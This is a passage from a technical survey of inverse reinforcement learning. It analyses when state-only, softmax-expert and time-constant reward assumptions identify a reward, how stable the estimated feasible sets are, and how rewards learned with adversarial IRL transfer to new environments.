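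A generative model is also a strong assumption, because a real learner usually has to reach a state through its own actions before it can observe anything there. AceIRL, the algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, doesn't need one. It chooses exploration policies that visit the parts of the environment where the reward is most uncertain, and in the worst case it needs the same order of samples as their uniform sampling with a generative model. Metelli and colleagues note that, for the Hausdorff distance used here, a learner without a generative model can't control the largest error in any entry, because some states may be almost unreachable. They suggest weighting errors by how often a policy can visit each state, and leave open whether Lipschitz continuity would still hold.

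The number of states is the larger obstacle, because the requirement grows with n² and even the smallest possible δ-dependent part grows with n. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) note that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces. They turn to linear Markov decision processes, which add structure to the environment.

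## State-only rewards with an optimal expert

Many goals are states of the world, such as a car parked between the lines or a mouse that has reached its food. A reward that depends only on the state, r(s), expresses such goals directly. It also leaves fewer entries to infer, 10 instead of the 40 in r(s, a) when there are 10 states and 4 actions. Many IRL algorithms have used this class, beginning with those of Ng and Russell.

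The class also gets rid of some odd explanations. In the two-outcome example, both actions in s0 now bring the same immediate reward, so "action only" and "action against outcome" drop out. The feasibility condition shrinks to

(p − 1/2)(r(s+) − r(s−)) ≥ 0.

An expert who chooses a1 at p = 0.7 must therefore value s+ at least as much as s−. Under every remaining reward, the expert will switch to a2 at p = 0.3 unless it values the two states equally. The unrestricted set did not imply this switch.

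### The inequalities and the cone

Let R be the vector of the n rewards, P_a the matrix of next-state probabilities under action a, and P_expert the same matrix under the expert's policy. The expert's value function satisfies V = R + γP_expert V, so V = (I − γP_expert)⁻¹R. An agent who takes action a once and then follows the expert gets R + γP_a V, while following the expert from the start brings R + γP_expert V. The expert is optimal if the second vector is at least as large as the first in every state, whichever action a is. R cancels, because the agent collects the reward of its current state whatever it does. Dividing by γ leaves Ng and Russell's condition:

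(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The inverse equals I + γP_expert + γ²P_expert² + …, which counts discounted future visits to each state. Let f(s, a) be the row for state s in the matrix that multiplies R. Each entry is the change in discounted visits to one state when the agent takes the expert's action in s instead of a. The condition is that the total reward from these changes, f(s, a)·R, is never negative. In the explicit form of the feasible set, the shortfall ζ(s, a) was free, but here it must equal γ f(s, a)·R, so the state rewards determine it.

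Each inequality defines a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. Without bounds on R, the feasible set is the cone where all n(k − 1) half-spaces overlap. The entries of f(s, a) sum to zero because both futures have the same total discounted number of visits. Adding a constant to every entry of R therefore leaves the inequalities unchanged, and the cone always contains the line of constant rewards.

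Sometimes the feasible set contains only constant rewards. Consider two rooms and an expert who changes rooms at every step, although staying is possible. The inequality for the first room requires the second to have at least as high a value, and the inequality for the second room requires the reverse, so the values must be equal, and so must the rewards. If rewards could depend on the action, a small reward for changing rooms would explain the expert's behavior. In the unrestricted class, each inequality has its own unknown, r(s, a), so all of them can hold strictly at once. State-only rewards have to satisfy n(k − 1) inequalities with n unknowns, and the inequalities can conflict.

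Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general case geometrically, treating each f(s, a) as a point in n-dimensional space and taking the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex set containing them. If the origin lies outside the hull, some reward makes the expert's action strictly better than any other in every state, and the cone has all n dimensions. If the origin lies on the boundary, nonzero rewards fit, but none makes the expert's action strictly better in every state. They conclude that no nonzero reward fits if the origin lies in the interior.

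That last conclusion doesn't account for constant rewards. The entries of f(s, a) sum to zero, so all the points lie in an (n − 1)-dimensional plane and their hull has no interior in n dimensions. The result is correct if "interior" means interior within the plane. The cone then contains only constant rewards, as for the expert in the two rooms. Small errors in the transition probabilities don't change this, because they move the points only slightly and keep them in the plane, but they can matter at the boundary.

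### The jump at p = 1/2

In the two-outcome example, r(s0) can take any value, so only the pair r(s+), r(s−) matters. With rewards in [−1, 1], the possible pairs form a square. For p above 1/2, the feasible pairs are the half with r(s+) ≥ r(s−), and for p below 1/2, they are the half with r(s+) ≤ r(s−). At p = 1/2, the two actions have the same effect, so the whole square is feasible.

The corner r(s+) = 1, r(s−) = −1 is feasible just above 1/2. The nearest point in the other half is r(s+) = r(s−) = 0, where each reward has changed by 1. So the Hausdorff distance between the halves is 1, the largest possible between any two feasible sets. The whole square is also at distance 1 from each half, because it contains the corner that the half lacks.

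Metelli and colleagues gave this example in 2023, with a true p of 1/2 + ε/4 and an estimate of 1/2 − ε/4. The errors in the next-state probabilities then add up to ε, and however small ε is, the distance stays at 1. (The main text of their paper prints the inequality for the estimated set the wrong way round, as r(s−) ≤ r(s+). The derivation in their appendix has r(s+) ≤ r(s−), as here.)

| True p | Estimated p | Distance with unrestricted rewards | Distance with state-only rewards |
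| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |

Unrestricted rewards do better in the first three rows because a small bonus for an action can offset an error in the transition probabilities. The "outcomes only" reward has D = 0.02 at p = 0.51 and D = −0.02 at p = 0.49, so an extra 0.02 for taking a1 makes it feasible again. A state-only reward cannot include such a bonus, because anything added in s0 benefits both actions equally. It can become feasible again only if the rewards for the outcomes change so that s− is at least as good as s+.

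The ranking reverses in the last row. Away from p = 1/2, the state-only set depends only on the sign of p − 1/2, so even a large error leaves it unchanged if the sign stays the same, while the unrestricted set shifts. The Lipschitz theorem for unrestricted rewards does not hold for state-only rewards, but in this example it fails only at p = 1/2.

### Sample sizes and conditions for stability

Suppose the learner knows that a2 leads to each outcome half of the time and has to estimate p from samples of a1. The estimate must fall on the same side of 1/2 as p. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, an estimate from m samples falls on the wrong side with probability at most exp(−2m(p − 1/2)²). For a 95% chance of finding the right side, about 150 samples are enough at p = 0.6, 15,000 at p = 0.51 and 1.5 million at p = 0.501.

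No finite sample size is enough for every p. Since the two halves are at distance 1, no estimate can be closer than 1/2 to both, so a learner that guarantees a smaller error has to identify the side. By contrast, for bounded rewards with no other restriction, a sample size fixed in advance works for all environments with the same numbers of states, actions and steps. In the worst case, then, restricting the rewards makes the problem impossible to solve with finite data.

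Exact ties such as p = 1/2 are fairly common. In a grid world, walking into a wall often has the same effect as standing still. If moves sometimes slip, separate estimates of the two actions' effects will differ slightly by chance, and the difference will impose an inequality that has no basis in the environment. Several of these inequalities can conflict so that only constant rewards satisfy them all.

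Metelli and colleagues left open which general conditions would restore continuity. One sufficient condition is β-strict separability, which Komanduru and Honorio introduced for a different purpose. A problem is β-strictly separable if some reward R* satisfies f(s, a)·R* ≥ β > 0 for every state and every action other than the expert's. They require the absolute values of R*'s entries to sum to one, but for continuity it is enough that each entry lies in [−1, 1].

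The proof mixes rewards. Let η be the largest error in any f(s, a), adding up the absolute errors of its entries, and suppose that η is less than β. A reward R in the true set violates each estimated inequality by at most η, because no entry of R is larger than 1. R* satisfies the same inequalities with at least β − η to spare. The mixture (1 − t)R + tR* with t = η/β therefore satisfies all of them. It also stays within the bounds and differs from R by at most 2t in any entry. The same argument works from the estimated set to the true one, so

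distance between the true and estimated state-only sets ≤ 2η/β.

With discounting, η is at most 2e/(1 − γ)², where e is the largest total error in any next-state distribution. The set is therefore Lipschitz continuous near any separable environment, with a constant that grows without limit as β goes to zero. In the two-outcome example, β is 2|p − 1/2| and η is twice the error in p, so if η < β, the estimate is on the same side of 1/2 as p.

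The learner doesn't know β, but the proof also works with the true and estimated environments swapped, so if the estimated environment has a margin β̂ greater than η, the distance is at most 2η/β̂. A learner with a confidence bound on η can therefore check whether the estimated set is reliable, but can't guarantee in advance that the check will succeed. The check always fails if the expert mixes actions with different effects in the same state, because those actions must then be equally good, and no reward can satisfy an equality with a positive margin.

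Komanduru and Honorio seek one reward under which the expert is optimal in the true environment, rather than the whole feasible set. Among all rewards whose estimated inequalities hold with a value of at least 1, their algorithm picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries. Requiring 1 instead of 0 rules out constant rewards. If every entry of each estimated f(s, a) is within β/2 of its true value, the chosen reward is feasible in the true environment.

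The number of samples needed for this grows as n² log(nk)/β², with huge constants. For 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, β = 0.1, 95% confidence and a probability of at least 0.1 of reaching each state in one step, the full formula gives about 430 billion samples. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) extends this kind of guarantee to continuous states by approximating the environment with b basis functions. The number of samples then grows roughly as b² log b, and the margin must also exceed an allowance for how quickly the optimality condition changes between states.

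Allowing the expert small mistakes also removes the jump. With the declared allowance ε of Kim and colleagues, the condition in the example becomes (p − 1/2)(r(s+) − r(s−)) ≥ −ε. The whole square is then feasible when p is within ε/2 of 1/2. As p moves further away, the condition excludes a gradually growing corner of the square. Lazzati and colleagues replace yes-or-no membership with a measure of how far the expert falls short of the best possible total under a given reward. At p = 0.51, the reward with r(s+) = −1 and r(s−) = 1 is infeasible under exact optimality, but the expert falls only 0.02 short by choosing a1.

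Such a small loss hardly matters for copying the expert at p = 0.51. But the two halves of the square lead to opposite predictions at p = 0.9, and the only evidence for deciding between them is the expert's choice between two nearly identical actions. This choice is conclusive under the exact feasible set because the expert is assumed never to make even the smallest mistake.

### Observing the expert in chosen environments

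In the two-outcome example, observing the expert at more values of p adds little, because every value except 1/2 gives the same inequality and none constrains r(s0). Other environments are more informative. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the learner set the transition probabilities freely and observe the same optimal expert in each environment. The feasible set is then the intersection of the sets from all these environments.

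Experiments cannot remove all ambiguity about the reward. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when one is a shifted and positively rescaled version of the other. They call this ambiguity representational, because it concerns only the units and the zero point. Constant rewards also remain feasible after every experiment. If the true reward R is not constant, the smallest feasible set that experiments can produce is therefore the two-dimensional set of all rewards aR + c with a ≥ 0.

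Their method gets close to this set in two stages:

- The learner pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay in the current state or switch to its partner. An expert who stays reveals that the current state is at least as good. One experiment tests all pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state, so about log₂ n experiments find it. The same procedure finds the worst state.
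- In each remaining state, the expert chooses between staying forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below the average reward of the gamble. Repeatedly halving the range of possible α, in all states at once, locates the reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

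Reaching an accuracy of ε on this scale takes on the order of log(n/ε) experiments in total. With n = 100 states and ε = 0.01, about 20 are enough. But each experiment reveals the expert's choice in every state, so the number of observed choices still grows with n.

The transition probabilities must also be accurate. Late in the search, two answers confine a state's reward to a narrow interval. An error in α larger than this interval can make the answers contradict each other, and then only constant rewards fit both. Choosing the environments therefore doesn't remove the instability of the state-only set unless the experimenter also knows their transition probabilities to high precision.

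In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add a known task reward to the person's unknown reward. In their driving example, the task reward is for parallel parking, and the unknown reward covers matters such as courtesy to pedestrians. They use a single environment in which the expert can stay in the current state or move permanently to a reference state. By varying the task reward, the learner can search for the value at which the expert is indifferent between the two. This takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states, since every state has the same reference state. For rewards in [−1, 1] and ε = 0.01, seven are enough. The known task rewards also fix the scale, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

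Experimenters seldom have this much control in practice, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner who must choose from a limited list of environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the feasible set. If V is an upper bound on the initial volume, the algorithm needs at most B ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of the best reduction that any strategy can guarantee with B experiments.

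The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid that the learner could change only by building walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth 0. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and selection heuristic left an error of more than 5 in some cell. Adding mazes chosen to shrink the feasible set identified the reward effectively. Walls help because they change distances. If an expert walks to cell x in an open grid, the learner can't tell whether cell y along the way is also worth something, but a wall that makes x much further away than y can force the expert to choose between them.

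In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove that no number of softmax experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state. A bonus for sunny days, for example, adds the same amount to the total reward of every policy, so it never affects the choices of softmax or optimal experts.

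If the learner cannot choose any of the tasks, identification is no longer guaranteed, but the number of mistakes is still limited. In Amin and colleagues' version, the learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε in value. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and plans with its centre. Each correction rules out at least the half of the ellipsoid on one side of the centre, and the learner encloses the rest in a new, smaller ellipsoid.

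No correction can eliminate rewards very close to the true one, so the shrinking stops after at most order n² log(n/ε) mistakes. For 100 states and ε = 0.01, the explicit bound is about 164,000. Amin and colleagues also prove that order n log(1/ε) mistakes are unavoidable in the worst case, so their earlier result is independent of n because the learner can choose the tasks. A learner who faces the same task repeatedly may make just one mistake and then copy the demonstration forever, without learning which feasible reward is correct.

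## State-only rewards with a softmax expert

In the two-outcome example, an optimal expert's choice of a1 shows only that one outcome is at least as good as the other, while a softmax expert's action frequencies also show the size of the difference. A state-only reward has n entries and the frequencies supply n(k − 1) numbers, so one environment is often enough to identify the reward up to a constant. With so few entries to adjust, sometimes no state-only reward fits the frequencies.

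### A linear system for the value function

Every reward that fits a softmax expert has the form λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], where v is the expert's value function. If the reward depends only on the state, this expression must come out the same for every action. Pick a reference action a0 and subtract its expression from that of another action a. The term v(s) cancels, which leaves

λ [log π(a | s) − log π(a0 | s)] = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a0)] v(s′).

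Cao and colleagues write this for all states at once:

λ Δlog π(a) = γ ΔT(a) v, for every action a.

Here Δlog π(a), on the left, is the vector of log ratios, which measures how much more often the expert takes a than a0. ΔT(a) is the matrix of differences in next-state probabilities, and only v is unknown. With a state-only reward, the expert can prefer a to a0 only because a leads to better states.

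Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward fits the policy if and only if this system has a solution. Given a solution v, the reward is r(s) = λ log π(a0 | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], where the expectation is over the next state s′ after taking action a0 in s. Replacing a0 with any other action gives the same reward.

The system has n(k − 1) equations and n unknowns, but adding a constant to v changes nothing, so there are effectively n − 1 unknowns. With 10 states and 4 actions, that makes 30 equations for 9 unknowns. Most policies therefore have no state-only explanation, so their feasible set is empty, which can't happen with an optimal expert.

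In the two-room example, the expert can stay or move to the other room. The log-odds of moving are γ(v₂ − v₁)/λ in the first room and γ(v₁ − v₂)/λ in the second, where v₁ and v₂ are the rooms' values. These are negatives of each other, so the two probabilities of moving must add up to one. An expert who leaves the first room 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time satisfies this. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the second room's reward is then 0.94 higher than the first's. If the expert leaves both rooms 70% of the time, no state-only reward fits.

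Estimation errors can also leave the estimated feasible set empty. Suppose the true probabilities are 70% and 30%, but the observed frequencies are 71% and 31%. These add up to 102% rather than 100%, so the system has no solution even though the true reward depends only on the state. When there are more equations than effective unknowns, this happens in almost every finite sample. The Hausdorff distance is then not useful, because the estimated set contains no rewards to compare with those in the true set.

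Cao and colleagues suggest using least squares to choose the v that makes the resulting reward depend as little as possible on the action. In the two rooms, this again gives a difference of 0.94. The remaining misfit can be used to test the state-only assumption. With 1,000 visits to each room, the standard error of the sum is about 0.02, so a sum of 1.02 is consistent with a state-only reward and a sum of 1.4 is not.

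### When only a constant remains free

If v solves the system, then v + κ is also a solution exactly when ΔT(a)κ = 0 for every action a. This means that the expected value of κ in the next state does not depend on the expert's action. Constant functions always have this property. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if no other function has it. In their terms, the kernels of the matrices ΔT(a) have only the constant vectors in common.

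A non-constant κ changes the reward by more than a constant. The change is κ(s) − γ E[κ(s′)]. It is at least (1 − γ) times the maximum of κ where κ is largest, and at most (1 − γ) times the minimum where κ is smallest, so it differs between these states. The dimension of a non-empty feasible set therefore equals the number of linearly independent functions κ for which E[κ(s′)] does not depend on the action. That number is 1 in the best case and n in the worst case, where no action makes any difference.

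The condition is easy to check when transitions are deterministic. E[κ(s′)] is then κ at the next state, so κ must take the same value in all states that the expert can reach in one step from the same state. We call two such states linked, along with any two states connected by a chain of links. If all states are linked, κ must be constant. Cao and colleagues call such an environment reward-decomposable and prove that, with deterministic transitions, this property is necessary and sufficient for identifying the reward up to a constant.

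The result extends to random transitions if the expert has enough actions. In every state, the number of actions with linearly independent next-state distributions must equal the number of possible next states. Combining the equations for different actions then isolates each next state, as if the expert could choose it directly.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a grid world that fails the condition. The cells are coloured like a checkerboard, and every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell. From any cell, the agent can therefore move only to cells of the opposite colour, so no link connects the two colours. With γ = 0.9, one can add 1 to the reward of every white cell and subtract 0.9 from that of every black cell without changing the expert's policy. The feasible set has two dimensions, however large the grid is. Adding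 an action for staying put links the colours and removes the second dimension, as does even one cell where the agent can bump into a wall and stay where it is.

Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as Atari games or robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, satisfy the condition.

If transitions are random and actions are few, linking all the states does not guarantee a one-dimensional feasible set. In an example with three states, action a1 leads from every state to the first, second and third with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a2 does so with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. All three states are linked, but both actions have the same chance of reaching the second state. Adding a bonus to that state's reward therefore leaves the policy unchanged, so the feasible set again has two dimensions.

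The kernel condition also matters outside the state-only class. Rolland and colleagues considered two softmax experts who share an environment and an arbitrary reward r(s, a) but have different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. They found that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrices ΔT(a) have rank n − 1, which is equivalent to the kernel condition.

To see why, suppose two rewards both fit both experts. Their difference must be a shaping term for each expert, so it equals w(s) − γ₁E[w(s′)] and also u(s) − γ₂E[u(s′)] for some functions w and u. Equating the two gives

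w(s) − u(s) = E[γ₁w(s′) − γ₂u(s′)].

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected next value of γ₁w − γ₂u doesn't either. If only constant functions have this property, w and u must also be constant. For identification, observing a second expert with a different discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the reward is state-only.

### How precisely the frequencies determine the reward

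In the two-outcome example with p = 0.6 and λ = 1, the system is a single equation:

0.1 (r(s+) − r(s−)) = log(π(a1 | s0) / π(a2 | s0)).

If the expert takes a1 55% of the time, the right side is about 0.201 and the gap between the outcomes is 2.01. At 56%, the gap is 2.41. An error of one percentage point in the frequency changes the gap by 0.4 because the equation divides the log-odds by p − 1/2.

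A gap of 2.01 is also slightly more than rewards in [−1, 1] allow. Rewards in this range can explain frequencies up to 90% if they depend on the action, but only up to just under 55% if they are state-only. No state-only reward within the bound is therefore feasible at 55%, so the rest of this example drops the bound.

The policy determines only this one difference among the three state rewards. The rewards of both outcomes can rise by the same amount, and r(s0) is again free, so the feasible set has two dimensions instead of one. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the general reason, which is that behaviour does not constrain the shaping function in a state that never follows another state. The expert never chooses whether to enter s0, so the value of s0 affects no decision.

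The restriction makes the set less stable. When the frequency changes from 55% to 56%, the state-only set moves by 0.20, because each outcome must shift by half of the 0.4. The unrestricted set moves by only 0.018, because the rewards for the actions can also change.

Precision also depends on the environment. The table shows how many observed choices are needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1 when its true value is 2 and p is known.

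| p | Frequency of a1 | Observed choices needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 69% | 2,900 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 40,000 |
| 0.51 | 50.5% | 4,000,000 |

Errors in estimating p also distort the computed gap. If the true p is 0.51 and the estimate is 0.49, a true gap of 2 is computed as −2. As the estimate approaches 1/2, the computed gap grows without limit, whereas for an optimal expert with bounded rewards the jump had a fixed size. If the estimate is exactly 1/2, no state-only reward fits the expert unless the expert chooses evenly, in which case every state-only reward fits.

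In larger environments, the singular values of the stacked matrices ΔT(a) play the role of p − 1/2. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. One of them is always zero because the stacked matrix maps constant vectors to zero. If the next smallest is close to zero, a small error in the log-odds can become a large error in v. Cao and colleagues therefore measure stability by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. Identifiability only requires the second smallest to be positive, so a reward can be identifiable in theory and still be almost impossible to estimate.

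### Adversarial IRL and transfer to new environments

The idea of linked states comes from work on learning rewards with neural networks. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method known as AIRL, which trains two models against each other. A classifier tries to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, and the learner adjusts its policy π to fool the classifier. The classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

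exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

g is meant to capture the reward and h the shaping. If training succeeds completely, the learner's policy matches the expert's and the best classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere, so f = log π(a | s). With λ = 1, log π(a | s) is the expert's advantage, which for deterministic transitions and a state-only reward equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). If all states are linked, the two expressions for f can agree on every transition only if g equals r and h equals V, up to constants.

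Fu and colleagues wanted rewards that still work when the environment changes. They call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the transition probabilities considered. Their first theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards are both state-only and that all states are linked. If the two rewards produce the same policy in the training environment, the learned one is disentangled for every environment, because the two can differ only by a constant, which never affects behaviour.

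The second theorem is a converse. If the true reward is state-only, a reward that is disentangled for all environments must be state-only too. In the paper's example, an agent goes from S to either A or B and then returns. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A learned reward of 1 for the action leading to A and −1 for the action leading to B explains the same behaviour. But if the two actions swap destinations, the learned reward is still higher for the first action, which now leads to B.

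For a softmax expert and rewards r(s, a), the converse holds in general. In an environment where all actions have the same effect, an expert with a state-only reward chooses each action with equal probability. Any reward that produces the same policy as the state-only reward in every environment therefore can't favour one action over another. However, Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that may also depend on the next state, and for those it is false, because potential shaping attached to the transition is a counterexample.

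Fu and colleagues first tested transfer in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when it could also depend on the action. When they then drew new transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, while the action-dependent reward did only marginally better than random choice.

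The kernel condition explains this success. The system has 48 equations for 15 effective unknowns, and if the transition probabilities are random, 15 of these equations are almost certain to be independent. Links alone don't explain the success, because 4 actions are too few to isolate up to 16 possible next states.

The larger tests used two continuous control tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the passage around the wall moved from left to right after training. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently found the goal. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Average scores over five runs with the disabled ant were as follows.

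| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL, transferring the policy itself | −58.8 |

GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, and GAIL imitates the expert without recovering a reward. AIRL was the only method in the table that learned to move the damaged ant forwards from demonstrations, but it reached only 41% of the score obtained with the true reward. GAN-GCL failed with a state-only reward, which shows that restricting the reward to states doesn't help if training fails. Fu and colleagues note that GAN-GCL did poorly even on the original task.

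The restriction also lowered AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, when the environment stayed the same. AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, as one might expect if the true reward also depended on the actions.

### Corrections to the link condition

Fu and colleagues call an environment decomposable if all its states are linked, where a link requires only that some state can reach both linked states with positive probability in one step. This definition doesn't mention actions, and Cao and colleagues point out that on some readings it is too weak. In their counterexample, all states are linked because every transition is possible. But the expert has only one action, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

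The gap is in the step where Fu and colleagues show that the expected shaping value of the next state is the same for all actions, and conclude that all possible next states have the same shaping value. This follows when transitions are deterministic, but not when they are random, because states with different shaping values can still give equal averages. Gleave and Toyer therefore restate the theorem with explicit actions and for deterministic transitions only, and Cao and colleagues cover the random case.

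*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) propose a different replacement. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's policy to get a single matrix P, and require that P − I have rank n − 1. The second paper presents this condition as necessary and sufficient when the discount factor approaches 1.

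This conflicts with the kernel condition. Differences between actions identify a state-only reward, and averaging over the policy removes them. The problem appears in the first paper's own example, which has three states. The agent can never leave the two outer states, and from the middle one, P leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. All states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that AIRL can't recover the reward.

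However, the thirds in P could come from the expert's choices or from random transitions. Suppose the expert has three actions in the middle state, one leading to each state, and takes them equally often. Then all three states must have the same value, and the policy identifies the reward up to a constant. If the expert instead has only one action, which leads to each state with probability 1/3, the policy gives no information about the reward. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can determine whether the policy identifies the reward up to a constant.

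The next table applies the three conditions to the examples so far. The last column, which is the kernel condition, gives the correct answer.

| Environment | All states linked? | P − I has rank n − 1? | Reward identified up to a constant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One action, every transition possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checkerboard grid without staying put | No | Yes | No |
| Same grid with a "stay" action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
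| Three states, two random actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three states with inescapable ends, three deterministic actions | Yes | No | Yes |

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also ask whether large environments satisfy their rank condition when P is unknown. They model each row of P as drawn uniformly at random from all probability distributions. One singular value of P − I is zero, and the others approach 1 as n grows. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern. They conclude that the condition holds with high probability and that the AIRL framework doesn't cause poor transfer.

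But these singular values stay near 1 because of the identity matrix I, which cancels in the difference between two actions and so is absent from the matrices ΔT(a). By a bound in the same proof, the random part of P has singular values of order 1/√n at most. If the transition matrices of two actions are both random draws of this kind, the singular values of their difference shrink at the same rate. With 2,500 states, the largest is at most about 0.08, so solving for v amplifies errors in the log-odds at least twelvefold. Under this random model, a two-action environment becomes worse conditioned as it gets larger, the opposite of what the result for P − I suggests.

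Kang's lecture note of 2026 returns to the comparison between actions. Its general condition for state-only rewards is equivalent to that of Cao and colleagues: only a constant Φ may make Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] independent of the action. For AIRL specifically, Kang lists four requirements:

- The true reward and the learned one are both state-only.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- All states are linked, and each of them follows some state.
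- Training reaches the exact optimum.

Gleave and Toyer also describe another problem with AIRL, which arises when transitions are random. Its function f depends on the next state s′, but log π(a | s) doesn't, so there may be no g and h that make the two equal. Kang discusses a variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the environment. This removes the mismatch, except for errors in the model, but identifying the reward still requires the kernel condition.

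Kang prefers Magnac and Thesmar's (2002) approach from econometrics. It lets the reward depend on the action but assumes that one action in each state, the anchor, has a known reward, usually zero. This also gives a unique reward, without any condition on links. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can explain in the given environment.

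Anchoring does affect predictions for other environments. In the two-outcome example, s+ and s− have one action each, so anchoring sets both their rewards to zero. If a2 is the anchor in s0, a reward of 0.20 for a1 explains why the expert takes it 55% of the time at p = 0.6. At p = 0.3, this reward still predicts 55%, but the state-only reward predicts 40%.

### Later transfer tests

Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite several studies from 2020 to 2022 that found poor transfer with AIRL, even after researchers replaced its original policy-training algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs less data. The two 2024 papers tested five transfers, each with five random seeds. Three transfers changed the layout of a maze, and two changed the ant by disabling legs or doubling their length.

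Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. The best method learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and then used SAC to train a new policy on it. In all five transfers, it performed nearly as well as SAC with the true reward. Using PPO for both stages also did well in the simplest maze transfer. These results suggest that training was at least part of the problem in the earlier studies. None of the tests checks the kernel condition, though, so a failed transfer could still mean that the demonstrations didn't identify the reward.

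The two papers explain the failure of SAC differently. The later one attributes it to the higher variance of learning from data that older policies collected. The earlier one attributes it to SAC's entropy bonus, which according to its proof adds to the recovered reward a term that depends on the expert's policy. But the proof assumes that the expert maximises reward alone, while the learner also has an entropy bonus. With a softmax expert that has the same λ as the learner, the extra term cancels.

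## Rewards that stay constant or change rarely over time

Another common restriction requires the reward function to be the same at every time step, though it may still depend on the action. If the task never ends, this adds nothing for a softmax expert, whose behaviour is then also the same at every step. If the task has a fixed number of steps H, the expert's behaviour changes as the end approaches because fewer steps remain to plan for. A single reward must then explain the expert's choices at every step.

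A small environment shows how much this helps. The expert starts in s0 and acts twice. Action a1 returns the expert to s0 with probability 1/2 + η, and a2 does so with probability 1/2. Otherwise the expert moves to s1, which has only one action. Let x and y be the rewards for taking a1 and a2 in s0, and let z be the reward in s1. Rewards are not discounted.

At the second step nothing follows, so a softmax expert's log-odds of choosing a1 over a2 are (x − y)/λ. At the first step they are

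(x − y + η(V − z))/λ,

where V is the value of being in s0 at the second step. The shift in behaviour between the two steps therefore shows how much the expert prefers s0 to s1. Suppose λ = 1, η = 0.1, and the expert takes a1 55% of the time at the first step and 50% at the second. Then x equals y, and V − z is about 2.0. Since V includes an entropy bonus of log 2, or about 0.7, the actions in s0 have a reward about 1.3 higher than s1. Only a constant remains free.

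If the reward could change between the steps, there would be five unknown rewards but still only two log-odds, so the feasible set would have three dimensions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that time-varying rewards, including those in continuous state spaces, are identifiable only up to potential shaping, with a separate potential for each step, and up to changes on state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero.

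With n states and k actions, a constant reward has nk unknown entries, while a softmax policy over H steps gives Hn(k − 1) equations. For 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, there are 150 equations for 40 unknowns. Most time-varying policies therefore fit no constant reward, and sampling errors alone can leave the estimated feasible set empty, as with state-only rewards.

### From paths to individual rewards

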